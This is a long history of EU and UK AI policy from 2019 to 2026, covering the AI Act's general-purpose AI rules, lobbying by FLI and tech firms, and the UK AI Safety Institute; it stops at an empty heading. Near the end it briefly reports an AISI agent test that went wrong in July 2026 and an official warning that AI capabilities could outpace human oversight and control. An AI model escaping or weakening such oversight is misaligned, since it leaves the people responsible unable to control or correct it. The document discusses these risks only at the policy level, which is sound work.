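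How well the Brussels effect works for AI depends on the rule. Training a second model just for Europe would be very expensive, so a company might apply a European rule about training to the model it sells everywhere. But it can easily show a warning label only to European users, or not release the product in Europe. The Brussels effect is therefore a better reason to work on how companies train and test models than on most other parts of AI law.

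In *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, Aird (2022) thought that newcomers to the debate relied too much on the Brussels effect. Busy officials elsewhere might copy a European law simply because it already existed. European rules could also change what people consider normal, or serve as a trial that advocates in Washington and London could learn from. A failed trial would also be useful if other countries noticed the failure before copying the law.

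Europe also has diplomatic influence. Torges pointed out that Britain, France and Germany have more influence in international bodies than their populations would suggest, and that Switzerland might mediate between the United States and China. National governments hold most of this influence, so it is a better reason to focus on foreign ministries than on the Commission.

By early 2022, supporters were also arguing that people concerned about AGI should first earn credibility in ordinary technology policy, because building a network and a reputation in Brussels takes years. Nobody yet knew what to ask governments to do about AGI, but they reasoned that people who had done competent work on product safety or data protection would be among those consulted when the question became urgent. Even junior posts could matter, because two or three relatively junior officials may draft a whole piece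 of legislation (Langosco 2019, *AI policy careers in the EU*). The argument for building credibility early works even if the EU has no influence on AGI today. Its weakness is that someone can spend a decade doing so and never find the right moment to use that credibility.

### The case against

No company in the EU was close to leading AI development. Torges named one European exception, DeepMind in London, and noted that Brexit would leave only Britain with authority over it. Castro (2019), writing from outside the movement, also argued in *Europe will be left behind if it focuses on ethics* that the countries that led in AI would shape its direction. If a few laboratories in California build AGI, their staff and the American government will make the most important decisions, perhaps before European regulators have any product to examine.

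The EU also has little say over defence. Langosco described a career in its institutions as a "bet" on trade policy, commercial standards and some research funding. If an American or Chinese military project produced AGI, the bet would fail however good the EU's rules were.

European policy work was also slow. Langosco's interviewees warned that a Commission official could get stuck for years in an unrelated area such as fisheries, though one estimated that becoming the top adviser on a subject like AI would probably take less than 20 years. New laws also take years, so someone who expected AGI within five years could reasonably doubt that a new law would have any effect in time.

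Aird concluded in 2022 that the EU was probably already getting enough attention from people working on AI governance. Only about five people from the movement were then working full time on EU AI policy, so this was a judgement about how much Europe mattered compared with the United States and China.

The debate continued after the AI Act became law. In *Europe's current role in the global governance of AI*, written at Talos Network some time after the September 2024 Draghi report on European competitiveness, Chiara asked whether the Brussels effect was outdated now that governments saw AI as a matter of national power. Chiara argued that Europe needed its own AI infrastructure, investment and expertise to have much influence, a view that became more prominent in 2026.

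### Which predictions held by 2026

The sceptics were right about the companies, since the leading developers were still American in December 2026 and the EU had no equivalent. They were also right about defence, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. The EU was also slow. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

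They were wrong if they thought the EU could not regulate the leading AI companies without having one of its own. The Act applies to American companies that sell their models in Europe, and its code of practice describes how they should assess the risk of losing control of AI. The expert group members who called such risks unrealistic in 2019 also seem to have misjudged what regulators would soon have to deal with, though AI has not caused the catastrophe that Metzinger worried about.

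Langosco's warning about slow careers was too pessimistic for AI specialists. The Commission created the AI Office in 2024 and recruited technical staff from outside, who could work on the most capable models without first spending years on unrelated policy such as fisheries. People who had learned EU policy early were better placed to apply, as supporters of building credibility had hoped. But the jobs existed because of a law that few of them had foreseen in 2019.

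The Brussels effect is harder to judge. BlueDot Impact's *Brussels AI Safety Meetup*, held when companies were already putting the AI Act into practice, still asked whether AI was an area where the effect "starts to lose its grip". Good evidence for the effect would be a safety measure that an American company introduced because of the EU and then applied to all its customers. Such a measure is hard to identify because several American companies had published their own safety policies before the code of practice existed.

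## 2021 and 2022: how general-purpose AI entered the draft AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, about a year after OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could write, translate and answer questions. The proposal had no rules designed for such models. By December 2022 the Council wanted to regulate them, but it left the Commission to define the detailed duties. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had hired its first EU staff only in 2021, got some of the credit for this change.

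### The intended-purpose gap

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by what they were for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in eight areas, including employment and education. Providers of high-risk systems had to manage the systems' risks, check the data behind them, document how they worked and show that they were accurate and secure. The draft set few or no requirements for most other systems.

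Whether a system counted as high-risk therefore depended on its "intended purpose", the use its provider described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) criticises the draft for relying heavily on this idea. It works well for a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs, but a language model has no single purpose, so its developer could honestly describe it without mentioning any high-risk use.

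Suppose an American company trains a language model and sells access to it. A firm of 20 people in Ghent builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the Ghent firm has to meet all the requirements, including those about training data it has never seen. The American company, which chose the data, has no high-risk duties. If the model has learned to rank women lower for engineering jobs, the Ghent firm has to find and fix this, and so does every other European firm that builds a hiring tool on the same model.

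At first, the Commission did not think this was a problem. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Council minutes in which the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". This position is coherent, because a law about uses should cover a harmful use whoever built the underlying technology. But the approach fails when the firm with the legal duty can't examine the model well enough to carry it out. It also leaves nobody responsible for dangers outside the listed high-risk areas, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

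### The Slovenian draft of November 2021

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, wrote the governments' first partial redraft after 18 governments had sent written comments. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) explained that a new article on general-purpose AI was needed because a company that supplies such a system may have little or no influence over whether the finished product complies with the law. According to the same report, several governments questioned whether the draft divided duties sensibly between the companies in the supply chain.

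Slovenia settled the question in the developers' favour. According to the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), general-purpose systems would have no intended purpose in the legal sense, and selling one "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. Whoever then gave the system a high-risk purpose would count as its provider. In the hiring example, the Ghent firm would still have all its duties and the American company would still have none, but the American company's exemption, which might have been an oversight before, would now be explicit.

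General-purpose AI thus entered the AI Act as an exclusion. For people worried about advanced AI, this was worse than the Commission's draft, but it gave them a definition and an article they could try to amend. Academics at the Brussels Privacy Hub also drew attention to the exclusion in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*.

### The Future of Life Institute's first Brussels campaign

In January 2022, FLI's EU team consisted of Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, who had done research for the Commission on trustworthy AI, and was hiring a third person. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the effective altruism movement's forum, Brakel and Uuk named two priorities, which were reducing the risk, including existential risk, from increasingly powerful AI and regulating autonomous weapons. They worked on the AI Act mainly through the EU institutions. They had also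 been in contact with the governments of Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and a few other countries, and noted that France, Czechia and Sweden would hold the Council presidency in turn.

Their work on the Act began before Slovenia's draft. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) used GPT-3's habit of linking Muslims with violence to argue that the law should cover more risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March 2022, offered politicians finished articles with a justification under each. Developers of general-purpose systems would have to:

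- meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible";
- assess foreseeable misuse, and keep checking for new risks;
- give safety information to the companies that used their systems;
- register the systems in an EU database;
- have an independent body assess them before they went on sale.

Little of the case for these articles concerned AGI. The Future of Life Institute's May 2022 paper, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, warned about biased output, leaked personal data and the cost to small European firms of making American models comply. It did not mention human extinction or loss of control. Brakel and Uuk thought many EU policymakers paid little attention to the longer-term effects of AI, but that people concerned about discrimination could want the same rules for different reasons. Arguing this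 way was good tactics and probably also sincere, since a flaw in a widely used model spreads to everything built on it. But a government could accept the whole argument and still think that losing control of AI was science fiction.

It also brought FLI allies. At a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, asked for general-purpose systems to meet Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported broad agreement among the speakers. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, compared the models to chemicals, whose makers are responsible for them even if they don't know every use. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued for testing a model once, at its source, instead of in many small European firms. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators,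 wanted "as few exclusions as possible".

FLI also backed a statement by European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups. In June, Uuk and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in an article, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022), that the Council's first redraft still failed to address the harms from general-purpose AI.

### The French draft of May 2022

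By then France, which took over the presidency in January 2022, had dropped the Slovenian exemption. On 13 May it circulated the Council of the EU's *Texte de compromis de la présidence* (2022), which replaced the exemption with three articles, 4a to 4c. These covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" or as parts of them. Developers would have to manage risks, check their data, write documentation, give users the information they needed, and meet the standards for accuracy and security. They would assess their own compliance, and would have to give information to companies that built high-risk products on their systems.

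In the hiring example, this would have left the Ghent firm with its own duties but required the American company to help it meet them. But there were two large exceptions, one for small and medium-sized developers and one for any developer that "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it didn't count if the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Still, the American company could have written "not for use in hiring" in its terms, and a regulator would then have had to argue that the company had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

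The French draft did less about extreme risks. It left human oversight out of the high-risk requirements that developers had to meet. The duties also covered only possible high-risk uses, so a developer would probably not have had to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

Governments discussed the text on 17 May. According to the minutes Schyns obtained, some welcomed the new articles and others said general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation". The Commission now supported including it.

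### What Google, Microsoft and others asked for

In April 2022, before the French draft appeared, Google vice-president Marian Croak told a Politico conference sponsored by the company that responsibilities needed to be clearer. Schyns explains this as meaning that companies adapting a model for a high-risk task should be responsible for compliance. Brando Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, and the German conservative Axel Voss, who handled the Act for his group, also spoke at the event.

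Google complained to the Commission that the French draft "completely shifts the burden" to developers. In a paper dated 11 July, the company argued that some of the requirements would be difficult or impossible to meet. Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI, because nobody could meet the high-risk requirements without knowing what a tool was for. In September, BSA, a software lobby that Microsoft helped to create, urged the EU to reject the proposals altogether. The American government sent the Czech presidency a paper that month with much the same objections.

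Microsoft's argument is partly right. Checking whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly requires knowing which jobs and applicants it will be used for. But a developer can test a model for security flaws and common biases before anyone buys it, and it is often the only company with access to the training data. It makes sense to divide the work between the developer and its customer, as the French draft tried to do.

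The lobbies also disagreed about who spoke for small companies. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, signed BSA's letter and pointed out that the rules could also cover European start-ups. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign, because the duties that large developers avoided would fall on them instead. The SME Alliance's argument seems stronger, since France had already exempted small developers.

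Schyns counted 1,012 meetings about AI that members of the European Parliament had recorded by mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. FLI was not among the ten most frequent visitors. The count misses many meetings, because most members did not have to report them, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, never had to.

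The political groups proposed very different amendments. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk, while the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists copied the Slovenian exemption. Members of Renew, the liberal group, proposed that original developers should only have to meet the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Schyns presents Renew's approach as close to the industry's, but Tegmark had asked for the same rules at the hearing, although FLI's written proposals went much further. The amendment could therefore count as a success for FLI when compared with no duties, or for Google when compared with the full set.

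### The Council position of December 2022

Czechia took over the presidency in July 2022 and kept the French articles, but it removed their immediate effect. The Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), dated 23 September, replaced "direct application of selected requirements" with an implementing act, a detailed regulation that the Commission would write later. The Commission would first have to assess the likely effects and consider what was technically feasible. Czechia also tightened the exemption for small companies so that large companies could not use smaller partners to escape the rules.

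The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the final text on 18 November and sent it to ministers unchanged, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2022). Ministers adopted it on 6 December. The Council's press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), stated that "certain requirements" for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose AI. In the hiring example, the American company would have had duties in principle, but they had not yet been specified. Schyns estimated that this would take at least another year and a half. The Ghent firm's duties were in the Act itself and did not depend on the Commission's later decision.

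### Two accounts of who won

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Politico described FLI as an effective lobby that had influenced some of the Act's most disputed parts. Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it, according to a summary by NEWS.am. Politico also described FLI's campaign to widen the ban on manipulative AI, which covered only "subliminal" methods in the Commission's draft. Tudorache was pushing for a broader ban too. Some people worried that FLI was drawing attention away from more pressing problems, and its links with effective altruism and with Musk, a major donor, could prove embarrassing.

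The article's best source was Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser. He called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise, though he found them sometimes too worried about technology. His remarks suggest that such a small team could get a hearing because few of the people who approached a parliamentary office could both explain a language model and draft an amendment. But Zenner was not neutral, because FLI's March paper credited Voss with an earlier version of its recommendation to cover general-purpose AI. He was praising people who had adopted Voss's idea, or at least shared it.

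A few months later, Schyns wrote that the technology companies' lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect", because the Council had postponed the difficult decisions. She acknowledged that the Council's secrecy made it hard to establish exactly what happened. Her employer campaigns against corporate lobbying.

The two accounts are compatible. The Council's position was a defeat for Google and Microsoft compared with the Slovenian exemption of 2021, since they had wanted no duties for general-purpose AI at all, but it was a partial victory compared with the French draft of May 2022. Bitkom, the German digital association, rejected even the postponement in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), because it did not want the Commission to decide such an important question outside the legislative process. BusinessEurope, the European employers' lobby, still objected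 at the end of November that regulating general-purpose AI broadly "defies the logic" of a law based on risk.

It is also unclear whether lobbying caused the postponement. Czechia's concern about technical feasibility resembles the complaints from Google and the American government. But some governments had opposed the French articles from the start, and the Czech presidency based its redraft on governments' written comments. One would expect a postponement from a presidency that needed agreement between governments that wanted rules and governments that didn't.

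### How much of the French draft came from FLI

FLI proposed new articles numbered 4a, 4b and 4c in March 2022, and France proposed new articles with the same numbers in May. Their contents differ too much for this to be strong evidence that FLI influenced France. FLI's article 4b required an independent assessment, but France let developers assess themselves. FLI's 4c made clear that several companies could be responsible for one system, while France's 4c let developers avoid the duties. France also exempted small companies, which FLI had not asked for. FLI reported in its May paper that France was considering moving the Slovenian article to 4a, so the numbers may match because both were following the same discussion.

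The definitions give FLI's case little support. FLI's list of what general-purpose AI can do, from image and speech recognition to translation, repeats the Slovenian wording, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces. FLI defined these systems by what they were "able" to do, with intended and unintended purposes, but France then made an important change by returning to what the provider intended. FLI's definition was better suited to the risks FLI cared about, because models sometimes acquire abilities that nobody planned, as GPT-3 did when it learned to write simple programs.

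The French draft adopted FLI's central demand, that developers should have duties of their own. But ALLAI, Voss and Russell wanted this too, and several governments had questioned the division of duties in 2021. FLI had been in touch with the French government by January 2022, and it probably helped move the Council away from a full exemption by supplying arguments and allies at the right time. The evidence does not show that France would have kept the exemption without FLI.

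### ChatGPT and what would have happened anyway

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twelve days after the ambassadors agreed the Council's text, so public excitement about the chatbot can't explain why governments decided to cover general-purpose AI. This timing is the best argument that the people who raised the subject in 2021 and early 2022 made a difference, because few voters had used a language model at that point.

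It is much less likely that the EU would have ignored general-purpose AI without them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes officials, members of Parliament and diplomats scrambling to keep up after ChatGPT's release. Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it could still add new rules. In April 2023 a group of researchers, several of them from the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued in a policy brief that the Act should not exempt the original developers of general-purpose AI. The brief had 57 supporting signatories, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. The researchers' campaign did not depend on fears about AGI.

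The early campaign probably helped governments prepare. When ChatGPT appeared, they already had a definition of general-purpose AI and had heard industry's main objections. Their Article 4b was one of the two texts that negotiators compared in late 2023, though the final rules imposed duties on the models themselves. If the Slovenian exemption had survived, ministers would have adopted it in the week after ChatGPT's release and then had to reverse their position during the negotiations.

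## 2023: the British government takes up extreme AI risk and founds a testing institute

In March 2023 the British government mentioned existential risk only in passing. By November it had hosted an international summit on the dangers of the most capable AI and founded the institute that became AISI. Ministers could change their minds without reopening a negotiation because Britain had no AI bill in progress, whereas the EU was halfway through writing a law when ChatGPT appeared.

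### From four words to a summit

The government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023. It proposed no new law and left existing regulators to apply general principles in their own areas. Politico later pointed out that the white paper had dealt with existential risk in four words, "high impact, low probability".

A week earlier, FLI had published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, warned in the Financial Times that the race to build "God-like AI" could destroy humanity or make it obsolete. On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, but the taskforce was originally meant mainly to give Britain its own AI capabilities.

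On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks discussed. Six days later the three executives joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak said he was looking at the issue "very carefully". In June he announced that Britain would host a global summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic".

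Later that month Sunak's government made Hogarth chair of the taskforce, which turned from building British models to testing other people's. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement may well explain why so much of the £100 million went to safety, though the government had promised the money before either happened.

### Bletchley Park and the new institute

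The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Guests included UN secretary-general António Guterres and American vice-president Kamala Harris, but the biggest celebrity draw was Sunak's interview with Elon Musk, according to GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023).

Two weeks earlier, Sunak had been pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (2023). He largely succeeded. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, but it did not oblige anyone to act on any of these risks.

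On the second day of the summit, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair. Its mission was to prevent "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute would first set up ways to test new models before release, so that developers were not "marking their own homework". Several leading companies agreed there to let governments test their models, but the agreement was voluntary.

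The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better. Ministers who doubted that AI could cause extinction could still accept this argument, because competent testers would be useful even if they found little to worry about. The argument also let the government act at once and decide later whether to legislate.

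### How the government moved so quickly

The government set up the unit mainly because Sunak wanted to. He needed no new law to do so, and because he was interested, officials elsewhere in government knew that helping the unit was a priority.

The unit also hired unusually well. The British civil service normally recruits through open competition and pays less than AI companies. The AI Security Institute describes itself as having "a unique structure within the government" that lets it work like a startup. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite the lower salaries, and cites the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, on its support for urgent specialist hiring. An earlier version of the institute's website also advertised substantial computing resources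 and priority access to the best models. Few other public-sector jobs offered these to researchers who cared about safety, which probably mattered at least as much as the hiring rules.

Sunak's advisers already knew where to find such people. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the summit and chaired the research funder ARIA, spoke at an effective altruism conference in London in June 2023. He urged anyone who cared about AI safety to take a job or secondment in government, citing a "huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was arranging to lend its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, to the technology department for one day a week. It had also contributed to GovAI's July 2023 paper on frontier AI and presented it to the prime minister's advisers.

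The existential-risk institutes had spent years building contacts like these. When the prime minister suddenly wanted specialists in 2023, the institutes' staff were among the few people who could recommend some.

### Whether effective altruists caused the change

In September 2023 the journalist Laurie Clarke argued in a Politico article, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, that people linked to effective altruism had helped to push existential risk up the British agenda. Three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations had received money from donors in the movement. One of them, the Center for AI Safety, had organised the extinction statement and received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). David Krueger, one of the taskforce's first two researchers, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy and called himself "EA-adjacent".

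The government disputed that the movement had this influence and said that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". That is a narrow denial. Clarke's evidence of access and appointments is good, but it doesn't show that the movement changed Sunak's mind. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said that existential-risk groups had been petitioning the government for years. "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it," he said. "I just think the world's gotten worse."

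Sunak had other reasons to act. Millions of people had tried ChatGPT, famous computer scientists were warning about extinction, and the heads of the leading companies had raised the subject with him in person. A summit also offered Britain a prominent role in technology policy after it had left the EU. Without effective altruists, Sunak would probably still have acted on AI in 2023, but it seems less likely that he would have founded a laboratory to test models for catastrophic risks. Their influence was probably greatest on the taskforce's work and hiring.

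The July paper explored licensing developers of the most powerful models, but Britain introduced no licences. If the network had controlled British policy, it would presumably have obtained more than a testing body that needs the companies' permission.

### Critics of the new policy, and the replies

Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, called the focus on existential risk "a really dangerous distraction" from harms such as bias and violations of privacy. Aitken also thought that talking about "frontier" models helped large companies, because they build these models and so governments have to consult them. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, which cites Clarke's article, similarly argues that fears about the future often drew attention away from enforcing existing laws during this period.

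Some people who worried about extinction also thought AI companies had too much influence. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, said that effective altruists had become "very subservient to the AI companies" and called this a "real regulatory capture story". Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected to the secondments, arguing that researchers could not be trusted as fair regulators if they had such close connections to the bodies they wanted to regulate.

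Open Philanthropy replied that people in the movement had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. Whittlestone shared the concern about companies dominating the discussion and said she had asked for more independent experts at the summit. Hogarth told the Financial Times that he worried about AI helping to design viruses and carry out cyberattacks, risks less speculative than a machine escaping human control.

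The complaint about companies seems to have been the stronger one. The companies had the prime minister's attention and were given no binding duties, although they did accept an outside examiner. It is harder to show that extreme risk crowded out other harms, because the government had already decided against any new AI law, including one on bias, in its March white paper, and the institute's founding document mentioned tools for checking training data for bias.

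The worry about close relations with companies returned in 2026, when Clifford took what the MP Chi Onwurah called a "global lobbying role" at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards the government had imposed. Clifford's 2026 job doesn't show that his advice in 2023 favoured Anthropic, but people who advise a government on companies that may later employ them have a reason not to offend those companies.

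### The change of name in 2025

Labour, which won the 2024 election, kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told MPs that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also got a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

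Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to Public Sector Executive, but part of it evidently did. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* complained that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses that make them risky for military use.

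The change mattered less to people worried about extreme risk than the new name suggested. Security had been in the institute's remit since 2023, and AISI still worked on loss of control in 2026. The new name may have protected the institute, because a government keen on economic growth could more easily defend spending to counter weapons and crime than spending on "safety", a word that opponents associated with slowing AI down. The change was a setback mainly for those who had hoped the institute would also study discrimination.

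### What the institute does in 2026

AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2026, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The earlier version of its website put the number at just over 30. Its staffing makes it a useful benchmark for the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers that AISI lacks.

The institute still mainly tests models, often before release. Testers may check whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon or can break into a computer network without human guidance. In May 2026 AISI published results showing that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Narayan told Parliament that the newest models were well above even that trend. Ministers can use such figures to decide how quickly hospitals and power stations need better defences.

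Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. In 2026 AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Cavanaugh was then a summer fellow at GovAI, which belongs to the same field as many of AISI's staff, so he is not a detached observer. Still, Anthropic would have had little reason to share an unreleased model with testers it considered incompetent.

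AISI disclosed that its test of an AI agent went wrong in July 2026. Narayan told Parliament that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated, and begun tightening its controls, including real-time monitoring and limits on internet access.

The 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. AISI will presumably get only part of this money, but the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives no separate figure for the institute.

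The institute has also changed leaders quickly. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been director for only a few months when he wrote *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). By November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell were in charge. According to the Cabinet Office, Jade Leung had a leading role in founding AISI and was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until she became vice-chair. Her dual role gave the prime minister unusually direct access to technical advice, but it also meant that two important posts had to be filled at once when she left them.

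### Testing without legal powers

AISI has no right to see a model, and it can't delay a release or make a company fix a fault. If a developer refuses access, AISI can still test the public version, but by then a dangerous model may already be on sale. It also can't make a company show it a model that is only used internally. Internal use has become more important as companies use AI to develop new models.

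Voluntary access let AISI test models within months of its foundation, without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. Engineers may also discuss a weakness more openly with a partner than with an inspector who could fine them. But the arrangement works best while companies want good relations with the British government. They could withdraw if a test threatened an expensive launch, or if the American government told them to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI's model of early access has already been "under threat".

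The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also says British policy lacks mandatory incident reporting, controls on internal use and a power to stop dangerous activity. The bill that Labour promised after the 2024 election would have made the institute an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, but no such bill had become law by December 2026.

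### What Burnham's government has changed

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, gave AI more political attention than it had received since Bletchley. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet. In September Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan sounded less interested in a law, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes John Buyers, a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can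 sue a developer who trains on their work without permission, but that is different from a ban on training. A rule about training in Britain also would not help AISI examine a model trained in California.

On 12 October, Narayan promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". The government would consider using its cyber security bill to deal with the reporting of serious AI incidents and the risk of losing control of AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The bill mainly concerns essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so it would be an awkward way to regulate AI developers.

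Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that AISI had sent him a written warning the day before. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reproduces the warning. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham's warning came from his own civil servants, who had tested the models, whereas Sunak had received such warnings in 2023 from campaigners, academics and companies. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute.

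He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. His four principles were that humans should remain in control of AI, that developers should report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check how developers managed risks, perhaps from inside the companies, and that AI should be a force for good.

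Like Sunak, Burnham consulted the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before acting, and planned to call OpenAI's. Byrne asked him whether the companies would accept these principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham answered that even people in the companies were now worried and thought governments should intervene. But he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, and as of early December they could still decline.

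## 2023: the negotiation over rules for the largest AI models

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position on the AI Act that included binding duties for every developer of a large general-purpose model. In November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct. In December negotiators reached a compromise that kept some binding duties for all these developers, but required only those with the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

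### Parliament's position

The governments had settled their position within days of ChatGPT's release. Parliament was slower, so its members had time to take the new technology into account, as Kutterer (2024) points out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. In March 2023 its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to treat any system that could write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings about AI that month, the busiest of the year for lobbyists, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

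Parliament then changed its approach and wrote a new Article 28b for developers of "foundation models", a Stanford term that means much the same as general-purpose AI models. These models would not automatically count as high-risk, but their developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

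In the earlier hiring example, the American company would have had to look for bias in its model before the firm in Ghent built anything on it. But the duties applied to models of all sizes, so a start-up would have had the same duties as OpenAI. More than 150 European executives signed an open letter against the draft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would leave the EU if it could not comply, but later took this back.

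### The two-tier idea

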